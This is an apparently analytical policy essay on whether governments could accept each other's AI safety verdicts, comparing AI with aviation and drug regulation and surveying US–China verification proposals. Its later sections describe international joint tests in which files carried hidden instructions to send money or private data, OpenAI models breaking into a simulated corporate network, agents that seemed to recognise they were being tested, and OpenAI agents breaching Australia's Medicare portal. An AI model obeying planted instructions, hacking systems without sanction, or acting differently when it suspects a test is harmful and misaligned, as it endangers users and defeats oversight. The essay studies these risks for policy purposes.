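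The answer is less certain for forecast catastrophes. If *L* were $1 trillion, the re-test would be worth its cost as long as refusing entry prevented more than 0.1% of the harm. That seems to justify testing almost anything, but refusing entry might prevent even less of the harm from a new disease or a model that had copied itself around the world. Nobody has a reliable estimate of *p* or *L* for such events.

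Australia is trying to influence what companies do abroad. In November 2026 its prime minister announced a regulator to enforce standards on all frontier AI companies that want to operate in the country, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The standards would cover security both during development and after release, and companies would have to report incidents quickly. The government has not yet set the penalties.

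Barring a model from the Australian market would not have protected the Medicare portal, but the threat of losing Australian customers might make OpenAI supervise its internal agents better. The FAA similarly uses access to the American market to improve foreign aviation oversight. This approach will work less well for Australia, whose market is much smaller, and not at all on a developer with no interest in selling there.

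### Products that people use at home

As with other imports, the harm from a faulty AI system often falls on people in the country that imports it. If a foreign program for reading scans misses tumours, the victims are patients at the hospitals that use it. A health ministry can protect them by keeping the program out, as the FDA did with heparin. It also has good reason to check foreign evidence, since a program that works well on one country's patients and scanners may work badly on another's.

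Chatbots are a less clear case. One that gives dangerous medical advice mainly harms the people who consult it, and a government can order the company to withdraw it. But some users will get around the ban, and copies will stay in circulation if the developer has published the model for anyone to download. Refusal therefore prevents a smaller share of the harm than it does for a hospital program, but probably still enough to make a re-test worthwhile.

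The same model can pose both kinds of risk. A government might reasonably accept an ally's finding that Claude gives sound advice to patients, and still want to know how Anthropic contains the model during hacking exercises. An import decision can do much about bad medical advice but little about a failure of containment.

### The approving state's own losses

A lax verdict often also harms the country that issued it. In 2025, at least 24 Indian children died after taking a domestically made cough syrup that contained nearly 500 times the permitted amount of diethylene glycol, according to FBC News' *WHO says India has much to do on toxic cough syrup* (2025). American airlines were flying the 737 MAX until the FAA grounded it, so American passengers ran the same risk as Indonesian ones. AI models under test can also cause harm in their own country. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026)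 describes how OpenAI models, including an unreleased prototype, got into Hugging Face, a New York-based platform for AI researchers.

Even rival states have some interest in each other's safety. If a model escaped its developer's control, the country where it escaped would probably be among the first to suffer. The United States and China therefore each have a reason to test their own models honestly for that danger, which makes each country's findings somewhat more believable to the other.

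India's experience suggests that this reason may not be enough. By October 2025 India required syrups to be tested for contaminants before export, but Dawn's *WHO says India has much to do on toxic cough syrup* reported that it had no such rule for syrups sold at home. Foreign buyers had got Indian regulators to act, but contaminated syrups continued to kill children in India. A government may also knowingly accept a risk to its own people if it expects a powerful model to bring large economic or military gains.

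The shared interest is also limited to accidents and misuse that could hurt both countries. If a Chinese model were unusually good at breaking into American networks, the Chinese government might regard that as a success.

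## Is there yet a safety verdict on AI that another state could accept?

No government has yet produced a complete safety verdict on a frontier model. Several can measure a model's abilities, and other states could already use some of those measurements. But governments have not agreed on how much dangerous ability is too much, and most countries do not require developers to get permission based on such a judgment.

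### What would count as safe enough?

Aviation authorities express much of their safety standard in numbers. Under guidance on the American and European rules for airliners, manufacturers should show that each type of failure capable of destroying the aircraft will happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would suffer each such failure about once in 330 years.

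Engineers can't fly a billion test hours, so they calculate a system's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. If two independent pumps each fail once in 32,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is (1 ÷ 32,000)², or about one in a billion. The 737 MAX showed that a safety case is unreliable when its assumptions are wrong, but a foreign authority can ask to see those assumptions.

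Medicines authorities use clinical endpoints, such as how long patients live or how long a tumour takes to grow. An authority and a drug's makers can disagree about which endpoint matters, as the FDA and the makers of sintilimab did, but both understand what each endpoint measures.

For frontier models, the most detailed public thresholds come from the developers. OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking includes any model that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. Two honest assessors could disagree about whether an attack was new. The US government is setting its own threshold in a classified process, so other governments cannot judge whether it is equivalent to theirs. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts this secrecy with the EU's practice of publishing the criteria for its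 risk tiers.

AI testers can't copy the engineers' calculation either, because nobody knows how to divide a model into parts with known failure rates. They have to run the model and count how often it misbehaves. If it misbehaves in a share *p* of tasks, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* independent runs is about e^(−*pn*), which falls to 5% when *pn* is 3. Ruling out a rate above one in a million with 95% confidence would therefore take about three million clean runs, and the result would hold only for tasks like the ones in the test.

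### Who tests, and what can they stop?

| Body | Access to models | Can a bad result stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) | Agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft | No |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Voluntary agreements with the same four companies and xAI | No |
| US National Security Agency (NSA), since June 2026 | Voluntary review before release, with classified tests | No |
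| EU AI Office | Developers have a legal duty to document their models and cooperate | Not in advance, but the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Companies must file generative AI services | It can hold up a service for the Chinese public |

AISI can influence a release but cannot forbid one. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that all were fixed before release. AISI was also the only body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to assess Claude Mythos before releasing it. But companies grant this access voluntarily, so a developer that expected a bad result could decline the test.

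The American tests are voluntary too. Donald Trump's order of 2 June 2026 created a 30-day review period before release, according to The Next Web, but when the framework was finished the White House would not say what it contained. Collin Hogue-Spears, a software security executive quoted in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, called voluntary review "the legal ceiling on executive AI review without Congress". But the law firm Ropes & Gray suggests in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that review periods and a tier of "trusted partners" could become something companies feel they have to comply with.

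The EU wants several independent checks on AI safety, while the United States relies mainly on internal or industry standards, according to Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom*. A European official may therefore be reluctant to accept an American finding that rests on a company's own tests.

Keeping competent staff is a problem as well. Chris Canal, whose company evaluates AI and who has worked with the British and EU governments, told Axios that British officials had several times left at short notice for jobs at OpenAI. Aviation and drug regulators also lose people to industry, but a young institute has fewer staff to begin with. A foreign government relying on AISI would want to know which staff remained and whether any testers were negotiating for a job with the company they were testing.

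### Three institutes test one model

In November 2024, government AI safety institutes from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States formed an international network. Their first joint exercise was close to an ideal test of whether one institute's results carry over to another. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes how the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model anyone could download, on the same public question sets.

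| Test | Singapore | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, correct answers | 89.9%, later 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Reading comprehension, combined accuracy score | 77.5% | 73.3% | 82.7% |

The first results on the mathematics questions differed by more than five percentage points, although all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The institutes shared their code, read the transcripts together and found that the teams had set different limits on answer length and that their software extracted final answers differently. Singapore's score rose by more than six points after they fixed these differences.

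The reading comprehension scores differed for another reason. The American team had spent more time improving its instructions and had asked the model to reason, while the British and Singaporean teams gave it basic instructions. None of the three results was wrong, but under a legal pass mark of 80%, the same model would have passed the American test and failed the other two.

These were easy tests of harmless skills, and the model was open to everyone. Disagreements over whether a secret model could help make a weapon would be harder to resolve, because the institutes could not freely exchange transcripts.

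### Nine languages and a wrong file name

The United States is not listed as a participant in either of the next two exercises. The *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2025) tested models in conversation in different languages. The third exercise tested agents, AI programs that plan and use tools to carry out a task. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two strands, one on fraud and leaks of private information and one on hacking.

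For the strand on fraud and leaks, the institutes gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, while others were innocent but required the agent to read a file or web page with a hidden instruction to send money or private data to a stranger. The larger agent behaved safely in 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one in 14% to 35%.

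The assessors often disagreed about what counted as safe behaviour. Two other AI models judged every result alongside human annotators. One model's verdicts differed from the humans' in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other's in 23% to 41%. The models' verdicts were usually more lenient, though in Mandarin both models were stricter. Humans also disagreed with each other, for instance about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

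The results in Farsi show why a safety score from one language may not hold in another, much as a drug trial's results may not hold in another population. The smaller agent leaked less private information in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team suspected this was because it was worse at following the hidden Farsi instructions and often failed to use the tools. The team therefore expected models to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable, so a good result in Farsi might not hold for the next version.

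In the hacking strand, the British, EU and Australian institutes ran two models on 119 practice tasks, ten times each, and varied the settings. Doubling the computing budget or rewording the instructions hardly helped, which is mild evidence against the idea that every small change matters. But faults in the test environment appeared in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. In one task, four of ten attempts failed because the instructions gave the wrong name for a file. An assessor who did not read the transcripts would have judged the model safer than it was.

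The "temperature" setting, which controls how random a model's answers are, did reduce performance, but for only one of the two models. That model is Model E in the statistical analysis but Model F in the summary of findings, so a foreign regulator who read only the summary would adjust the wrong model's settings.

### What the network agreed in 2026

In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Britain became its coordinator, according to DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement that the members published in February 2026. Under these points, testers should decide in advance what they want to learn, describe their methods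 well enough for others to repeat the work, check transcripts for faults, report uncertainty, and consider different languages and cultures. The US government also published the points, in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, so it was still in the network despite missing two exercises.

The members left five questions open:

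- whether a test needs a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to real harm
- what to test first when money and staff are short
- which results and methods to share, and which to keep secret
- how flexible a common report template should be
- how to test a whole product and not just the model inside it

Recognition would depend on most of these. A state cannot rely on a foreign report that leaves out the method, yet a full description of how a model was tested on biological weapons could help someone build one. Canada's institute has since argued for being open about a test's purpose and method but keeping dangerous datasets and ways around safeguards secret, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

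The network's first detailed guidance followed in July. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) covers tests that software can run and mark, mostly tests of ability. It leaves out agents, tests of safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, studies of how much a model helps a human do harm, and how to interpret results. ICH's guidelines for drug trials do cover interpretation, including what to do when one region's results differ. Starting with the easiest part is sensible, but a government deciding whether to trust a frontier model needs the parts the AI network has postponed. The members have said they will turn to agents next.

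### Why a result may not carry over

Two teams that agree fully on method may still be testing slightly different things. NAAIMES points out that companies hosting the same model can run it with different limits or in a compressed form, which changes what it can do. Results also depend on how long the model may reason, how many attempts it gets, and whether its safeguards are on. A score therefore applies to a model and its settings together, unlike the weight of a pill, which two laboratories can measure and agree on.

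A model may also detect that it is being tested. In the third joint exercise, one agent invented a false identity as instructed, then advised using "such simulations responsibly and ethically". Seah and colleagues counted at least seven English cases in which an agent seemed to recognise that its surroundings were simulated. A good result is less reliable if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test, and NAAIMES warns that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. Repeating the test abroad would not help if the model recognised the repeat as a test too.

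Frequent updates are a more ordinary problem. Aviation authorities have detailed criteria for deciding which design changes need a new foreign review, but AI institutes have no agreed way to decide which model updates are significant enough to need retesting. Until they have one, a cautious state would have to treat each new version as untested.

Finally, a test of ability does not show what a model will do with that ability. A hacking test could have shown that Claude was able to break into a company's systems, but not that it would attack a real company during an exercise. AISI's September test of GPT-6 Astra did measure behaviour, by looking for unsanctioned attacks. The network has not yet agreed on how to run such tests.

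### A finding another state could use

On 1 December 2026 AISI published the kind of result that could cross a border. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute describes a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Its testers told two OpenAI models to break in without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures:

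| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model | None | – | – |

The model succeeded in all twelve runs. If its true success rate were 78%, it would do so only about 5% of the time, so the true rate is probably higher. The comparison with the older model shows that the network was not simply easy to enter.

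If Japan wanted to check the result, it would need a copy of the simulated network, which AISI took five months to build with the security firm SpecterOps, and OpenAI would have to provide the model with its hacking safeguards turned off. Three runs would then cost about $500 in model usage, less than it would cost any drug regulator to check a foreign trial. If the success rate really is at least 78%, all three runs would fail only about 1% of the time, so three failures would strongly suggest that something was wrong.

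Japan could also act on the result without repeating the test, for example by telling power companies to strengthen their networks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had reviewed the test's design, told organisations to reassess their defences at once.

Japan could not treat the result as a verdict on the product its citizens use. The public version has safeguards that the test version lacked. The simulated network had nobody defending it, and a set-up error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The result also came too late to affect the launch. AISI tested the model between 10 and 13 November, and the findings appeared about two weeks after OpenAI began selling it. OpenAI had already rated the model "Critical", and AISI said its results supported that rating.

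A state can more easily accept a foreign finding that an AI model is dangerous than a finding that it is safe. One well-documented test in which a model breaks into a computer system proves that it can do so under those conditions, whoever ran the test. A failed attempt proves much less, because a better prompt or a larger budget might have led to success. Recognition agreements for aircraft and drugs mostly cover findings that a product is safe enough. For frontier models, governments are closer to being able to share warnings than findings of safety.

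Even warnings go out of date quickly. In April no model could reliably finish AISI's earlier simulation, a small and weakly defended network. Eight months later, two models beat a far harder one every time. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." A treaty that named a specific test could be out of date before parliaments ratified it.

### Legal routes for ordinary AI products

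Under Article 39 of the EU's AI Act, an organisation in a country that has an agreement with the EU can already do the work of a "notified body", which checks products against EU rules, if it meets the same requirements or ensures an equivalent level of compliance. *Article 39*, a guide by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, links this provision to a recital that favours mutual recognition of test results wherever the assessor is based, in line with the EU's World Trade Organization commitments.

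Accepting foreign test results could work well for a program that reads medical scans, because the task is narrow and the developer can freeze the version. A Canadian laboratory could run the program on images with known diagnoses and count the tumours it missed. Accreditation networks could help vet the laboratory. National accreditors assess laboratories against common standards and check each other's work, so a regulator can trust a report from a laboratory it has never visited. Hong Kong already accepts foreign telecoms tests on this basis.

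*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) proposes certification as a way to connect different countries' AI rules. Google's charitable arm funded the work, and large companies would gain from fewer duplicate checks, but small companies might gain more because they have the least money to spend on learning several sets of rules. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI site, makes a similar case and adds that countries could share tests even if some made them compulsory and others did not.

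Article 39 resembles the 1998 US–EU agreement, which worked for telecoms equipment but not for medical devices. An AI program that diagnoses cancer is closer to a medical device, so this history is a reason for caution.

The stronger objection is that Article 39 does not cover frontier models. The European Commission's *Article 39* places the provision in the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medicine. General-purpose models like Claude and GPT fall under different rules, and the AI Office supervises them directly, without notified bodies. Accreditation would also be awkward for frontier testing, because it suits laboratories that repeat a settled method, and frontier testers have to keep inventing new ones.

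Memoranda between institutes are more flexible. Britain and the United States signed one in April 2024 to develop tests together, and South Korea and Singapore recently finished joint tests of whether AI agents leak data. These memoranda let testers learn each other's methods, as the FAA did in its shadow reviews, but they don't oblige either government to accept the other's results.

### What allies could agree to now

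CEPA reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants an American-led forum to set standards, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supports an American standards body. Japan leads a separate project within the G7. CEPA's writer argues that London is the best place for independent appraisals. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, doubts that any single outside tester could set standards for the world.

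Allies could start with a narrower agreement, modelled on the one for sharing drug factory inspections, to accept each other's measurements but not each other's decisions. The network's guidance already describes most of what this would require: a written plan agreed before the test, a record of the exact model version and settings, and complete logs. The accepting institute could also read a sample of transcripts, which is how the three institutes found their mistakes in 2024. Developers would have to agree to let the institutes share results and some transcripts with each other.

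American secrecy would limit even this arrangement. Bradley calls the partnership between the British and American governments "very robust" and credits the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The United States could probably show those partners classified test results. But only four of the network's ten members belong to the alliance, so Japan, South Korea and the EU might learn that a model had passed an American test without learning what the test was.

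## Could the United States and China accept each other's AI safety verdicts?

The United States and China could not accept each other's AI safety verdicts at present. The two governments have agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents, but neither has publicly committed to accepting the other's judgement that a model is safe. Several research groups have proposed ways to go further, mostly on the assumption that the two countries will continue to distrust each other.

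### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The two countries' first formal step was a narrow agreement in November 2024 on the use of AI in nuclear command and control, which Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) mentions. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at their summit in Beijing in May 2026. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, China announced a new AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while Washington at first issued no matching statement.

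On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). The two sides kept US chip export controls out of these talks (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Six days later, after Xi's visit to Washington, both governments said they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree*).

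On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release (ChinaTechNews, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

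Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports that the US Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips that same week, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Neither government seems to have announced a separate session of the November dialogue. The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

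A country can act on an incident notice without first deciding whether the sender's testers are any good. If China reported that one of its models had broken into a power company's network, American officials could check their own power companies at once. To accept a verdict that a Chinese model is safe, they would have to rely on tests they had not seen. The same difference appeared in the US–EU agreement on drug factories, whose system for warning about dangerous products worked for years while recognition of inspections stalled.

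The channel could still become more useful. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the American think tank IAPS, suggests adding a joint review after each incident, with technical officials and people from industry. That would be closer to aviation, where the country that designed an aircraft takes part in investigating its crashes.

### An aviation agency for AI

The fullest proposal built on aviation would have an international body check governments instead of models. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, call it the International AI Organization. It would certify that a state has adopted common minimum standards and can enforce them, and the state's own regulator would deal with the companies. In the version they sketch, each state would have to license three things:

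- frontier models trained with more than a set amount of computing, for example 10^24 operations
- companies that use more than a set amount of computing for training
- data centres above a set size, for example 1,000 specialised chips

The two example thresholds are reasonably consistent. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 might achieve in training. A thousand such chips would perform 4 × 10^17 operations a second and reach 10^24 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A data centre just large enough to need a licence could therefore take about a month to train a model that also needs one.

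Certified states would enforce the standards through trade. They would refuse products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could also stop selling those states chips. In a stricter version, a state would have to write these restrictions into its own law to keep its certificate. A common weakness of treaties is that punishing a violator costs money and each member would rather leave it to the others. The stricter version addresses this because a government would have to change its law to avoid imposing the punishment. Trager and colleagues concede that the arrangement could unravel if one of the largest markets left.

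Trager and colleagues model their proposed AI body mainly on ICAO, which has much less power. ICAO's audits have force only when states such as the United States act on them. The AI body would also depend on its members' laws, but those laws would apply much more widely. A poor FAA rating affects only a country's airlines, whereas an AI import rule could apply to a car because an engineer had used an uncertified model to design the brakes. Customs officers could not tell this by looking at the car, and Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods.

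The slow pace of ICAO's audits would be less of a problem for AI, because only a few countries have frontier developers and an international AI body could visit them often. The great powers' conflicting interests are a larger difficulty. Trager and colleagues contrast AI with aviation and atomic power, where the five permanent members of the UN Security Council have had broadly similar interests. With AI, a state might use the monitoring to learn what its rival's best companies can do. They suggest reserving seats on that body's board for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear technology.

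American membership looks unlikely for now. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trager and colleagues allow for a smaller group of states to begin without the rest, but a group of American allies would not help the United States and China accept each other's verdicts.

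Some Chinese researchers have called for mutual recognition. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), whose two leaders work in Beijing and Cambridge, urges major economies to be the first to recognise each other's test results and certificates for high-risk uses of AI. It cites ICAO as one of its models but warns that AI governance cannot simply copy existing institutions. The proposal concerns uses such as medicine or finance more than frontier models, and it would put the United Nations at the centre, which the current American government would probably reject.

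### Proposals that assume little trust

Certification would still require each country to trust the other's regulator to treat its own companies honestly. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a pact could work without that trust if it set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Each side would hold back only if it were confident enough that the other was doing the same, and the proposals below mostly concern how to provide that confidence.

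The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that brings Chinese and Western researchers together, published the most recent of them, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), on 24 November. Shih, Song and colleagues first turn broad goals into claims that somebody can check. A promise to develop AI responsibly is too vague to check, but somebody can check a promise to run a particular test on a particular model before release. They then describe three approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and note that some of the mechanisms are much more mature than others. These approaches correspond roughly to methods that other writers have discussed.

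Oversight relies on people, such as auditors, inspectors and employees who report wrongdoing. Aviation and drug regulators work mostly this way. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protection as a useful measure and says that developers' self-reporting does not replace outside checks.

With a cryptographic proof, one government can check a test result from the other country without seeing the model. The two governments first agree on the code for the test. The developer then publishes a digital fingerprint of its model, runs the code on the model in private, and produces a mathematical proof that this code gave this result on the model with that fingerprint. A writer for Lawfare argues that the United States and China could use such techniques to verify an AI treaty while keeping their secrets. But the proof does not show that the test was a good one,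 or that the developer has no second model with a different fingerprint.

AI infrastructure, meaning chips and data centres, is easier to count than ideas. The Oxford Martin School's 2025 study *Verification for International AI Governance* used deliberately pessimistic assumptions to analyse several possible agreements. It found that states could verify many of them without speculative new technology. Some of these could be verified with existing hardware, and others only after large investments. Verifying rules on AI in data centres appeared possible within a few years, given serious effort.

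That is encouraging, but a government that verified that its rival was following such rules would still not know whether the resulting models were safe. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of verification methods, also leaves out how the United States and China would each check that the other enforces the rules at home. Audits of aviation and drug regulators examine this kind of enforcement.

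The same overview relies on a single analysis for its claim that outsiders could detect a secret facility with the computing power of 10,000 H100s. At the speed assumed above, such a facility would reach 10^24 operations in about three days. Smaller sites may also be detectable. If they are not, a hidden site with half as many chips could pass Trager's example threshold in under a week.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that believes superhuman AI could cause human extinction, would avoid judging models' safety. It reasons that governments can count chips, but nobody can yet test whether a highly capable system is safe. Its draft agreement (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that limits how much computing anyone may use to train a model and restricts dangerous research. Inspectors would track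 chips to enforce the computing limits. Existing applications that the coalition considers safe would stay available.

MIRI's plan requires the least agreement about evidence but by far the largest sacrifice. An aviation authority that could not test a new kind of engine would refuse to certify it, so there is some precedent for stopping when safety cannot be tested. But the authority would not ask every other country to stop building engines. The restriction on research would also be much harder to verify than the limit on computing, since a few people can develop a better algorithm without a large data centre.

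| Proposal | What a state could check | What it would still accept on the other's word |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictional certification | The other state's laws and its capacity to enforce them, through an international auditor | That its regulator judged each model honestly |
| Safe AI Forum | Specific claims about models, developers or data centres | Anything the agreed claims leave out |
| Oxford study | Whether data centres follow agreed rules | That models built under the rules are safe |
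| MIRI draft | The number of chips and how much training they do | That no banned research is under way, and that no chips are missing from the count |

### The case for trying

The United States and China already rely on common safety rules in aviation and drug regulation, despite being rivals. Trager and colleagues quote a Chinese aviation law that recognises foreign airworthiness certificates if the foreign requirements meet ICAO's minimum standards, a rule worded almost exactly like the one in the Chicago Convention. The American and Chinese aviation authorities accept a few of each other's findings, and China helps run ICH, which writes the guidelines for drug trials.

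The two governments also fear some of the same accidents, such as a model escaping its developer's control. Trager and colleagues point out that the great powers share an interest in preventing catastrophes and in keeping dangerous models away from smaller actors. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) cites experts who likewise saw room to cooperate on cybersecurity and crisis management.

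In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress. The institute recommends using the dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in capability and to prepare ways of verifying them.

### Secrets, incentives and chips

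An inspector of an AI company could learn things with military value. To judge a frontier model properly, a tester may need to know how the developer trained it and how to get around its safeguards. Even a published standard can reveal sensitive information. Trager and colleagues imagine an algorithm that makes training ten times more efficient. A regulator that knew of it would want to lower the computing threshold for licences tenfold, but announcing the change would reveal to every rival that such an algorithm existed.

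Each government would also gain from a lenient verdict on its own models, because its companies could release them sooner and its armed forces might use them. To see how much this matters, suppose that 20% of models are dangerous, and that a competent tester flags 90% of the dangerous ones and mistakenly flags 5% of the safe ones.

| The government's conduct | Chance that a model is dangerous if the government reports a pass | Chance that it is dangerous if the government reports a danger |
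|---|---|---|
| Reports every result | 2.6% | 82% |
| Hides half of the bad results | 12% | 82% |
| Hides all the bad results | 20% | No reports |

If a government hides half of its bad results by reporting them as passes, a pass becomes much less reassuring, because many passes are now hidden bad results. A reported danger is still as informative as before. A rival's admission that its model is dangerous is therefore more credible than its assurance that a model is safe, unless the rival is inventing dangers to scare the other side into slowing down.

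The companies' secrets already cause conflict. Lim and Kok mention American accusations of AI theft, and one of the main complaints is distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. A Chinese institute that tested an unreleased American model would collect such answers. Export controls make the mistrust worse. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts saw the new chip restrictions as a test of the two countries' improved relations. Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development because he thinks that would help China catch up, so he has little reason to accept any test that delays an American release.

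Finally, banning a Chinese model would not protect American networks from attacks by that model from abroad, so a reliable safety verdict would be less useful for a model than for heparin or an airliner. This weakens the case for making recognition a condition of trade, but not the case for sharing warnings.

### What could the two sides share safely?

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) argues that talks on nontechnical matters, such as each country's framework for managing AI risks, are less likely than technical ones to help Chinese developers. Officials could compare who has the authority to stop a release, for instance, without discussing how developers trained the model. RAND answers the objection that Chinese researchers will discover most American secrets anyway by arguing that even a few months' lead could matter if progress speeds up.

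The Carnegie Endowment (2026) goes a little further with what it calls "AI safety in parallel". Each country would work on safety separately but share some information about new threats and how to detect dangerous abilities. Governments would discuss the more sensitive subjects, and experts would discuss the rest in unofficial meetings. Carnegie thinks both countries have useful experience to offer, although research on frontier AI safety is newer in China. The Americans might therefore give away more technical knowledge than they received, at least at first.

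The IAEA's handling of intelligence is a partial precedent for protecting secrets. After inspectors found hidden nuclear sites in Iraq in the 1990s, the agency began to use intelligence from its members while protecting the sources. It limited access to a few staff, made them sign confidentiality agreements and let states brief its director in private. An AI body could similarly adopt a state's recommended standard without being told the technical reason for it. Trager and colleagues expect that the most advanced states would still withhold some information that would benefit the public if shared, and that an unexplained standard would persuade fewer people.

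Cryptographic proofs and repeatable tests appeal to people in both countries. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong calls for third parties to run repeatable tests and for AI systems to keep tamper-evident records. This is close to the Lawfare argument, and the overlap may matter more than the technical details of either article, because each country would suspect a trap in a method designed only by the other.

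### From shared words to shared findings

The possible steps below run roughly from the least trust to the most.

| Step | What each side has to trust | Aviation or drug counterpart | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared terms | Almost nothing | ICH's common format for drug applications | Drug regulators already knew what they wanted to measure |
| Incident notices | The other side will report at least some real incidents | US–EU warnings about dangerous medicines | A company can hide an AI incident more easily than an airline can hide a crash |
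| Common test methods | The methods will not help the rival more than they help safety | ICH's guidelines on running trials | Some AI test methods are dangerous to publish |
| Parallel tests of one open model | The other side will report its results honestly | A multiregional drug trial | The models that worry the other side most are the secret ones |
| Observed audits | Observers will not carry off secrets | The FAA's shadow review of China's ARJ21 jet | The FAA could compare Chinese tests with very similar American rules |
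| Reliance on a finding | The other side's testers are competent and honest | Aircraft parts and repairs that the US and China accept from each other | An airline can inspect a part, but a government cannot examine a model it has no access to |

The White House said in September that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Xinhua's English report on the Shenzhen meeting still used "artificial intelligence". Agreeing on what counts as a serious incident would be more useful than agreeing on a name for the technology. Officials need to know, for example, whether to report a model that enters a foreign computer system but takes nothing.

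**Incident notices.** A government can only pass on what its companies tell it. OpenAI reported the breach of Australia's Medicare portal about four weeks after documenting it, so a fast line between Washington and Beijing would be of little use unless companies also had to report incidents to their own governments quickly. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. Exchanging routine notices of small incidents would be one way to form that habit, and would let each side compare the other's reports with what it had learned for itself.

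China does not belong to the network of AI institutes that Britain coordinates, but its testers can already read the network's published guidance on automated tests. The exchange of practices that Bessent expects could start with that guidance, without either side having to disclose how its own models scored.

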